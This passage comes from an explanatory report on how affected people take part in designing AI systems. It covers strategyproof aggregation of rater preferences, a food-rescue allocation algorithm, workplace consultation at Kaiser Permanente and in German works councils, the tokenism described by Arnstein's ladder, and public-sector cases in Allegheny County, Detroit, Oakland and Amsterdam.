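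Manipulation may still be rare or difficult, since those two voters need to know roughly how the others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people may have less incentive to misreport if they lack this information or do not know which method will apply, but they warn against relying on such ignorance. Keeping the method secret would also conflict with giving people a formal voice through a published procedure.

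In particular settings, some methods remove the incentive to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer uses the average, the third person can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating.

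But the median would not help the ten patients. The median of the 100 gains and losses is +1 whether the ten lose 8 or 12, so the rule passes in both cases. Using the median prevents exaggeration because the size of extreme reports does not affect it, even when those reports are true.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this trade-off. With some existing training methods, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that never rewards dishonesty can, in the worst case, achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, where $k$ is the number of raters. The paper's own method takes a median of the raters' estimated preferences and gives them only a small incentive to lie. It approaches the best result as the number of raters and the amount of data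 grow, but only under further assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) gives a counterexample in which two parties repeatedly select the data that train a model, and neither can ever gain by misreporting. This result is more encouraging for negotiations between two sides than for a large crowd. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that paid raters may misreport to gain influence or money, while methods that adjust raters' weights over time largely assume that raters are honest.

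Raters can also misreport their views without trying to gain influence. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, cite research showing that annotators under heavy workloads and strict quality checks tend to give the answers they think the client expects. A developer could therefore recruit raters from many backgrounds and still get answers that mostly reflect its own opinions.

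### A food charity's voting algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was an early project that covered every step from choosing participants to testing the combined result. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

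The researchers recruited donors, recipient organisations and volunteers through the charity's email list, and included the three staff members who oversaw the matching. Over a year, the participants helped build 23 models of their preferences. Each participant first chose between pairs of invented recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, recent donations and other factors. A computer model learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten said the learned model represented them better and five chose the rules they had written.

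The answers depended on how the researchers asked. One staff member prioritized poverty and income when writing rules, but travel time when comparing pairs, because the pairs brought daily operations to mind. This person eventually chose the learned model, judging it more practical.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. On average, the participants gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about five times the influence of each of the eight people from recipient organisations. The software shows its top twelve recommendations to a member of staff, who makes the final choice.

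Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
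| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm shared the food more equally and sent more to poorer areas, over slightly shorter distances. But this was a simulation, so it does not show whether staff would follow the recommendations or volunteers would accept the trips. It also compared the algorithm only with staff decisions and random choice, not with software that the charity's managers specified alone. Such software might have done as well, since much of the old inequality came from staff choosing recipients they remembered. Random choice reduced the Gini index further, to 32, though without favouring poorer areas. The test is good evidence that a collectively designed algorithm can work, but it only weakly supports the claim that participation caused the improvement.

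The project also left out the people who eat the food. The charity did not have their contact details, and Lee and colleagues thought these clients knew too little about how it operated, so staff from the recipient organisations represented them. The clients might have cared about something the factors did not cover, such as whether the food arrived when they could collect it. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute partly to relying on volunteers.

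Participants generally considered the process fair, and several came to sympathise with the staff who had to make these choices. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but learned that some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained.

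## Consulting workers about AI in their workplace

The food charity's staff and partners helped set the priorities for its software before it was built. Many employees, by contrast, hear about an AI system only after their employer has chosen it, so when they are consulted, they are asking for changes to an existing design.

### An experiment in three German firms

The most direct test of whether such consultation can improve a design is an OECD laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms, described in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). The experiment used a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and changes to the simulation could affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system and agreed on a design that, in their judgement,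 preserved the firm's productivity gains and made the jobs better.

Suppose a simulated system sends an assembly worker one instruction every 30 seconds. After the firm consults its workers, the system sends ten instructions at once and the worker chooses the order. If output stays the same, the worker gains some control over the job without hurting the firm. Managers might not have thought of this, just as the managers in Freeman and Lazear's example overlooked green paint. A simulation also lets people react to what a system does to them, which is easier than judging a written plan.

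The evidence for both gains is the participants' opinion. People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to favor it, and nobody worked under this one for a year. Firms that let researchers study consultation may also have better relations with their works councils than most. The experiment therefore shows that the two sides can agree on such a design, but not how often they would or whether the design would work as they expect.

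Milanez calls for studies with more participants in other sectors and countries. A larger study could have managers redesign the system alone in half of the firms and after consulting workers in the other half. Workers who had taken no part in either redesign could then try both versions while researchers measured output and strain. This would show whether consultation had produced a better design than managers would have chosen alone.

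### The Kaiser Permanente agreement

Kaiser Permanente is an American non-profit that provides health insurance and medical care. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees. In August 2025, negotiators for the two sides agreed on a text about AI. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive attempt by a major healthcare employer and its unions to involve workers in every phase of decisions about AI.

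The agreement sets up a national task force of five labour and five management members. It also gives Kaiser's more than 3,500 "unit-based teams" the job of looking for problems that AI could help solve. In these teams, frontline workers meet regularly with their managers and often with doctors. The teams will receive training, and a better database of their projects should let one region see what another has tried.

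An agreement that predates these talks still protects Kaiser's workers against layoffs when the organisation restructures or introduces new technology. This may make them more willing to suggest uses for AI, because a good suggestion is less likely to put them out of work.

The text itself, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), is mostly advisory.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Limits |
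|---|---|---|
| AI projects in two or more of Kaiser's regional markets | The task force shares information, discusses plans and makes recommendations | Kaiser does not have to follow the recommendations |
| Ideas from frontline teams | Training and a better project database | It is unclear how ideas will reach the task force |
| AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline | The task force may discuss it | No specific rules for its use |
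| New AI that monitors productivity or performance | Kaiser informs the union | Disputes go only through local contracts |
| Human judgement | AI should complement it, and people should be able to intervene | Only "as appropriate" |

The clause on monitoring imposes one of the few firm duties. Kaiser must tell the union about new monitoring AI, but the clause does not require it to consult the union or get its consent. The clause also does not cover tools already in use. A union that thinks Kaiser has failed to give notice must use the procedure in its local contract, because the clause rules out the national agreement's dispute procedures. Disputes over the same software could therefore have different outcomes in different regions.

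The agreement's wording on early involvement is also weaker than the account given by Kochan and colleagues, who say employees will have input throughout the life of a technology, starting with identifying the problem. The agreement promises to incorporate employees' input, but it introduces the list of phases with the words "may include". It also leaves existing local rights in place, including the right to bargain over the effects of a change.

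Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble, which contains the clauses on monitoring and human judgement, sets out shared values without clear, enforceable protections. They suggest that local contracts may address such protections more. The national agreement gives the unions information and a forum for making recommendations, but not co-determination.

### The dispute over early involvement

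A group of 17 union and 17 management representatives worked out the proposals at six meetings, each lasting two or three days. They disagreed most about when to involve workers. Union representatives wanted to take part from the "inception" of a project, when people define the problem and compare possible solutions. Managers often agreed in principle, but some thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning.

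If a hospital wants to use AI to shorten its patients' phone calls, workers have a say in what the system is trained to do only if they help define the problem. They can then ask whether shorter calls are the right aim. If they join at implementation, they can still ask for better instruction on the new software.

Management's main objection was that consultation would be too slow. It argued that AI changes quickly, Kaiser has competitors, and busy union representatives would need time to assess unfamiliar tools. The union side replied that involving workers late also caused delays. Its members described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking staff, and finished tools that did not reflect the views staff had given. They argued that frontline workers could find such problems before they became expensive.

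Either side could be right, depending on how often early consultation prevents later repairs. Suppose it adds $d$ weeks to a project, and that repairing a badly designed system takes $R$ weeks. If the probability of needing the repair is $p_0$ without consultation and $p_1$ with it, consultation saves time on average when

$d < (p_0 - p_1)R$.

If consultation takes 4 weeks and repairs take 20, consultation must reduce the probability of repairs by more than 20 percentage points to save time overall. A fall from 35 to 10 per cent would save 5 weeks of repairs on average, while a fall from 15 to 10 per cent would save only one. The union's examples show that late consultation can cause delays, but estimating these probabilities would require records from many projects. Besides the delay, patients or staff may be worse off until the system is repaired.

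Managers also objected to the unions' proposal to join Kaiser's existing technology committees, saying that these often discuss financial or confidential matters and need specialised knowledge. Union representatives argued that more openness, particularly about AI in personnel decisions, would reduce workers' fears. They added that workers would trust reassurance from union leaders they knew, and managers seemed to accept this. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* presents the point about reassurance as the researchers' finding, but the report by Kochan and colleagues attributes it to the union representatives.

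The need for confidentiality depends on the stage of a project. A hospital has good reason to keep competing suppliers' prices secret, but nurses can explain what goes wrong on the phone before any supplier has made an offer. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to keep workers out of the earliest stage, where the unions most wanted a role. Later, a few representatives could see commercial information under a duty of secrecy.

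One manager had the more practical worry that a contractual promise of involvement "at inception" could lead to many grievances about whether Kaiser had consulted early enough, since ideas and trials can start anywhere in such a decentralised organisation. The final text omits the phrase and makes the task force a forum for "early engagement". This wording is easier for Kaiser to comply with, so it gives the unions less to enforce.

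Few of the managers in the talks decided which technologies Kaiser buys. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in several of the existing joint bodies. Kochan and colleagues recommend that the executives who choose the technologies sit on the task force. Otherwise, its labour members could spend their time persuading managers who cannot change the system.

The researchers had unusually good access, but they were not complete outsiders. Before bargaining, Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in technology decisions, and he presented it again to the negotiating group. Both sides could comment on a draft of the report. The team attended the unions' private meetings but none of management's, so its account of managers' unstated reasons is more tentative.

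### From agreement to practice

Pay negotiations nearly took priority over the AI agreement. The Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, and its largest group of Southern California and Hawaii clinicians began a four-week strike in January 2026.

 

Kaiser ended national bargaining during the second strike and negotiated with each local union instead. The local unions reached agreements in March, and the two sides attached the AI text to each new contract. They also promised to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership.

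The AI text gave them 120 days after ratification to set up the task force. In July 2026, Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch as a next step. By late September, MIT Sloan had reported that Kaiser was upgrading the project database. The upgrade may help teams find each other's ideas, but it does not show that any AI system now works differently.

Other reports are mixed. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) describes workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic as shaping AI investments and the design of tools. HCA and Mayo Clinic are not parties to the Kaiser agreement, so hospitals evidently have other ways to involve staff.

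Three months earlier, call-centre nurses at Kaiser had complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). The Alliance represents only about a quarter of Kaiser's workforce, so its agreement may not cover these nurses. Their complaint still helps show what the agreement could do, because it concerns the objective itself. If the Alliance's members made the same complaint, the task force could discuss it and recommend a different target, but Kaiser could keep the old one.

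### German rights over monitoring technology

German works councils have a stronger right under the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing or using technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides. Austria and the Netherlands also require works councils to approve monitoring technology.

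This right can cover a good deal of AI, since software that assigns or scores work usually records how people do it. But the right alone does not let the council choose what the system should maximise. For example, a council could refuse to allow individual call scores while the employer still aimed for shorter calls. The council might also use its consent to bargain over that target, much as the food-delivery council used its consent to pursue unrelated demands.

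Greco (2023) reports on research by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady into call centres at telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives in both countries protected employees' privacy, though in different ways. Doellgast considers legal rights crucial to giving workers a say. The British call-centre representatives, by contrast, often could not find out what the software was scoring.

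Deutsche Telekom's group-wide works council has negotiated agreements on new digital technology since 2016. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) describe a manifesto on AI, a "digital roadmap" and a more flexible type of agreement for IT systems. They credit the council with important effects on how the company introduced AI. But the company is an internationally known example, so it is probably not typical.

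A broader survey suggests that many works councils struggle to use their rights. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) draws on interviews with managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and with works council members at 233 of them. Every company had a works council and at least 50 employees.

| Stage of a new technology | Works councils that took part | Companies where employees took part |
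|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35% | 32% |
| Introduction | 53% | 49% |
| Monitoring its use | 44% | 41% |

Both columns come from the works councils' answers, and they show the same problem as the Kaiser talks. Workers and councils are least likely to take part in planning, when the company makes the main design decisions. The legal right to withhold consent has not been enough to change this.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack divide the companies into two "worlds". In about half, management regularly involves the council, while in the rest the council has to fight repeatedly for rights it already has by law. Krzywdzinski's report on the 2024 survey, *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* ("Two worlds of AI at work"), found that the second group had sharper disagreements about the length of trials, outside experts, performance monitoring and the use of data.

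The number of surveyed companies with a formal agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The two samples differed, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years. Most surveyed companies still had no such agreement. These counts also do not distinguish agreements that changed a system's target or limited the use of its data from those that merely promised more discussion.

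### Surveys that link consultation with better outcomes

In early 2022, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, consultation and training were associated with better outcomes for workers. Among all surveyed workers who used AI, four in five said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more.

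Workers were less happy about surveillance. Among those who reported that AI involved collecting data, 62 per cent in finance and 56 per cent in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform. A majority in both sectors worried about their privacy. Consultation about an AI system could therefore cover both how it helps workers do their jobs and what data it collects about them.

Cazes, writing for the OECD, reports a similar pattern in European data. Among companies that adopted technology with AI components, those with some form of worker representation had better working conditions and were more likely to give workers social support.

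In the first wave of the German survey, employees were more accepting of AI where works councils or employees had been involved. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* also links early works council involvement with fewer reports of work becoming more intense. It attributes these reports to employees, although the survey interviewed only managers and council members. A council member who helped introduce a system may be inclined to think colleagues like it.

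Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025) ("Progress with co-determination benefits everyone") summarises research on robots by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Oliver Schlenker. When companies automated, production workers were less likely to lose their jobs if they had a works council. The companies with works councils also provided more training and had faster productivity growth. Robots are different from software that scores calls, but the result suggests that companies can still benefit from new technology when workers have a stronger voice.

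The other study, by Toralf Pusch and colleagues, is about AI itself. In Böckler Impuls (2026), Bettina Kohlrausch, scientific director of the institute that publicised it, says co-determination seems to be an important reason why AI need not destroy jobs, though she also calls the findings a snapshot. The publication belongs to a union-linked foundation, and unions have an interest in this conclusion.

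Employers can decide how to use the time that AI saves. Among German companies whose managers saw productivity gains, 82 per cent used them to improve products and reduce errors, and 70 per cent to reduce overtime. About 47 per cent reduced the intensity of work, and 40 per cent cut staff. A works council may gain most from bargaining over this choice, because it can accept the productivity target and still influence who benefits.

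### What the correlations cannot show

Managers may be more willing to consult when they expect workers to like a system. In an invented example, companies introduce 100 AI assistants and 100 monitoring tools. They consult workers on 80 of the assistants but only 20 of the monitoring tools. Workers are satisfied with 70 per cent of the assistants and 30 per cent of the monitoring tools, whether or not anyone consulted them.

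| | Satisfied after consultation | Satisfied without consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Monitoring tools | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All systems | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

A survey that ignored the type of system would show satisfaction 24 percentage points higher with consultation, even though consultation had no effect. Researchers can compare similar systems if they have recorded how the systems differ, but two call-scoring tools may still differ in ways that a survey does not measure.

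Good management and dangerous work can bias these comparisons in opposite directions, as they do in studies of safety committees. The surveys also cover only people who are still at work, so they omit anyone who lost a job when their employer introduced the system.

The German results give another reason for caution. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of managers who saw high acceptance of AI among employees rose from 15 to 25 per cent, and the share of works council members who did so rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Works council involvement did not change significantly over the same period, so it probably does not explain the rise. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that people had become more familiar with AI, partly through using chatbots in their private lives.

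Workers' acceptance of a system is also weak evidence that its objective improved, since they may just have got used to it. Researchers could get better evidence by using a survey to ask what changed after consultation, such as whether the employer removed a measure, raised a threshold or added a limit. They could then compare injuries, errors and output before and after the change.

The OECD surveyed managers about 15 types of algorithmic management tool, including software that tracks location or monitors the tone of calls. In the United States, 76 per cent of managers said their firm had at least ten of them, while firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain most often had between three and five. European workers' rights, including works councils, may have held the number down, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Japanese firms most often had only one. Nor does having fewer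 tools necessarily mean that a firm has better ones.

Krzywdzinski told heise online that consulting works councils may sometimes slow the introduction of a system, but that the time is well spent because it helps make the system socially sustainable. The available surveys are consistent with this view, but they do not measure how much time consultation takes or what a company would have done without it.

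The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers across 13 countries. The first round took place before ChatGPT was released, so the forthcoming data can show whether the association with consultation also holds for more recent systems.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs from November 2025 to September 2028, will examine the role of works councils more closely by combining German administrative records on firms with new surveys of employers. The researchers will study whether worker representation affects firms' decisions to adopt AI, the kind they adopt and how they use it. Unlike the Weizenbaum survey, which included only companies with works councils, a study of this kind could compare firms with and without one. If the records cover several years, the researchers could also check whether the two groups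 already differed before AI arrived. They would still need to explain why only some workforces elected a council, since workers may elect one because they already distrust management's plans.

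## Consultation that does not change the decision

Tokenism is participation that goes on record but has no real chance of changing the decision. It can be hard to spot because a token consultation produces the same kinds of minutes, attendance lists and comment summaries as a genuine one. For example, a survey that asks only whether a works council took part in planning an AI system will count both a council that rewrote the system's target and one that only sat through a presentation.

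### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known account of tokenism comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and took many examples from it.

| Rung | What citizens can do | Arnstein's label |
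|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme themselves | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote officials on a particular plan | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that officials cannot change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, often from a few seats on a board | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions in surveys and hearings | Tokenism |
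| 3. Informing | Hear about the plan | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to correct their own behaviour | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to somebody else's plan | Non-participation |

Kaiser's AI task force can only make recommendations, so it would probably be on the placation rung. Safety representatives who mainly pass on management's messages would be lower.

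Arnstein objects that consultation does not oblige officials to act on what they hear. People also tend to answer within the limits they think exist. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was possible. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. Call-centre workers might similarly ask for a clearer dashboard if nobody tells them that their employer could stop scoring individual calls.

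Consultation did change a plan in Denver, where city planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no vote, but they changed the programme's purpose, so their participation was not token in the sense used here. Arnstein admits that her ladder of participation is a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

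### Four questions to ask of a record

A rung describes a group's formal powers, but not whether officials took a particular consultation seriously. Four questions about the record can help settle that.

- **Was the objective still open?** If the developer had already fixed the training target, participants could influence only the remaining details. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, in a proposal that the residents had played no part in writing.
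- **Did anyone have to answer?** A duty to reply in writing, with reasons, makes it harder to ignore an objection. It also lets outsiders judge whether the reasons were any good.
- **Could the answer be "do not deploy"?** Some people object to a system's existence, and better safeguards do little for them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI and left their basic rejection of it unchanged.
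- **What changed?** The best evidence is a comparison of the specification before and after the consultation, with a reason for each difference.

Judging a consultation only by whether it changed the plan can mislead. Suppose warehouse pickers ask for a lower speed requirement and the vendor responds by changing the voice in their headsets. The vendor can record a change, but the pickers have gained almost nothing. If pickers at another warehouse approve the plan as it stands, the consultation there would be genuine even though it changed nothing.

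### How often people can influence the model

Research projects that advertise participation seldom give people a say over the objective. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Participants in all 80 projects helped to shape the user interface, such as how the system explained its output. They could comment on the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds in only eight projects. No project let them rule out using AI.

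Most of the contact was also brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, through interviews, surveys or role-play, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Some projects replaced affected people with stand-ins, such as actors who played patients. The researchers blamed targets set by their superiors and a lack of time and money. One researcher in industry admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing.

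No project let participants reject AI, but a project that ended that way would probably not appear as a paper about designing an AI system. Delgado and colleagues also searched mainly computing conferences, which would miss most agreements between unions and employers. But they sampled only projects presented as participatory, so the typical AI project presumably involves people even less. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion by Corbett and colleagues, who applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research. Most of that work informed or consulted people without sharing control with them.

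*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, seems more encouraging at first. It records the stages at which people took part, and a project can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Projects with participation |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
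| Model development | 9 |

Only six of the atlas's 131 projects were public consultations, whereas consultation dominated the earlier sample. Much of this difference comes from how Mushkani selected projects. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and leaves out those that merely tested a product on users. These rules would have excluded most weak consultations, and Mushkani warns against using the atlas to estimate how common any kind of participation is.

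Despite their different selection rules, both collections suggest that participation rarely reaches the stage where developers turn an aim into something a model can optimise. Helping to define the problem is valuable, but the objective can still go wrong later. For example, parents and a public agency might agree that software should find children in danger, and the developer might then train it to predict whatever the agency records.

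### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using software to score families reported to its child-welfare hotline for possible maltreatment. The county had commissioned an outside ethics review and later published evaluations of the tool, and it considered the process a model of responsible AI. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compares this process with police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland, using 22 official, community and other public documents.

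The county said in its published FAQ that it had sought the community's input at various meetings, six of them specifically about this project. The participants listed in its process evaluation were its own caseworkers and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the software would score are not listed as participants in any of the documents, although the advocacy groups may have spoken for some of them.

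People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. Presenters explained that it used only data the county already held. That answer would not satisfy somebody who objected to the use of existing data. A county presumably has more records on families who rely on public services than on families who pay for private ones, so poverty may count as a sign of danger in a score built on those records.

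Affected families raised this objection in a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county recorded the objection, even to reject it. The ethics reviewers had concentrated on accuracy and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool. But a score can predict the county's records accurately and still rest on an objective the families consider wrong.

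Caseworkers influenced results more than the families did because they could depart from the score. Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which the county took up reports about Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9 per cent by considering each family's situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. They corrected individual decisions without changing the objective, so the county depended on them to keep doing so.

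### Detroit's police cameras

In 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software to use with Project Green Light, their camera programme. A coalition of civil rights groups then opposed the technology at several council hearings. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it.

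The council extended the contract. One member, James Tate, explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that this reply reduced a claim about racial injustice to a preference, which the council could outweigh with somebody else's.

However, victims of crime are affected people too, and Petty's side lost a vote in an elected council that had the power to let the contract lapse. That is different from speaking to a body with no power over the decision. The stronger complaint is that the public debate came three years after the police had bought the software, when ending its use meant taking away something they already relied on.

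Continued pressure led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what counts. Petty called the exception a "predictable slippery slope" and, after years of campaigning, described being "beyond exhausted".

### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

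Oakland, California, created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. The city council must now consider the commission's recommendation before approving a surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected.

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped residents in Oakland. The law already allowed for refusal when anyone proposed a particular technology. The commission was independent of the police. The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful. The police also had to report on its use every year. All four conditions came from political organising outside the police department.

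The commission still had serious weaknesses. Its nine members were volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit in 2021 alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission requested. The council has to consider the commission's advice but does not have to follow it. Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception, which the law's campaigners immediately saw as a way to evade it. The contrast with Detroit is therefore smaller than it first appears. Pandey and Saxena do not report how often Oakland's council refused a technology, which would be the most direct evidence of the commission's influence.

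### Does record-keeping filter out refusal?

Pandey and Saxena use these cases to describe a "legibility trap", their explanation for why consultation so often fails even when officials mean well. An agency can only account for participation it has recorded, and it chooses in advance which categories to record, such as the number of meetings or the themes of the comments. A request for clearer explanations fits these categories, but a demand to abandon the system does not, so the agency leaves it out or files it as something milder.

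In an invented example, a city asks residents which features of a planned benefits algorithm it should improve. A resident writes "Do not build it", and an analyst files this under "trust concerns". The final report recommends a leaflet to build trust. More detailed record-keeping would not help, because the city had already assumed it would build the system when it asked the question.

The 22 documents are good evidence of what agencies chose to publish but much weaker evidence of what officials heard. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team wrote Allegheny County's report on developing the tool, also co-authored the 2019 study in which families objected to it. At least one developer therefore knew of the objection, though it is missing from the official record. The account of Detroit's council meeting comes from a local radio station, so it reflects what a journalist selected as well as what the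 council said.

The documents also cannot show that record-keeping caused the decisions. Officials might understand a demand to stop but refuse it because nobody can make them comply. Both authors coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed. They chose the three cases to show different versions of the problem, which is reasonable for developing a theory but makes the cases a poor test of it.

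They say a single well-designed project would refute the theory if it gave a community real control over a working public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such project in the research they reviewed.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, the affected people put their refusal in writing, which helps to separate poor record-keeping from a lack of power. The city developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics of a welfare application to determine whether investigators should examine it. From autumn 2021, the developers presented their plans to the city's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups.

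In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop the experiment. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk.

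Suppose 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, or 30 in 1,000, and a model catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. Because there are so many more honest applications, it flags 97 of them and only 24 fraudulent ones, so four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, which could make its flags more useful than in this example. The city's existing investigations also found no wrongdoing more than half the time.

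The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the model. The Participation Council's refusal had reached the right officials in plain words, so the loss of objections from the record cannot explain why they rejected it. They had the authority to continue and thought the model would help. That theory better fits *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, which lists proportionality among the model's advantages and does not mention that the Council had advised the opposite.

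Early tests found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. The developers gave some cases in the training data more weight and others less, and the difference seemed to disappear. In 2023, they then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers were also reviewing.

Accounts of this pilot differ. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, was no better at finding the applications that needed attention, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman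 responsible for social affairs, ended the project for that reason in November 2023.

Alderman Groot Wassink stopped the model 20 months after the Participation Council had asked the city to do so. The council's advice may have contributed, since it raised the same worry about discrimination, but the disappointing pilot and his political judgement seem to have mattered more. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had also just recommended ending the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizens played a crucial role in the model's development. That is fair insofar as they got variables removed, but the city rejected their main advice.

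The city's aim of finding suspicious applications was never open to discussion either. De Zwart asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Members of the Participation Council would have preferred the city to deal with living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients.

In December 2023, within weeks of the decision to stop the model, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that had established the Participation Council. The city council agreed (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone does not show that the two events were connected, but a right to advise is insecure if the government being advised can abolish the advisory body.

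### Is token participation worse than none?

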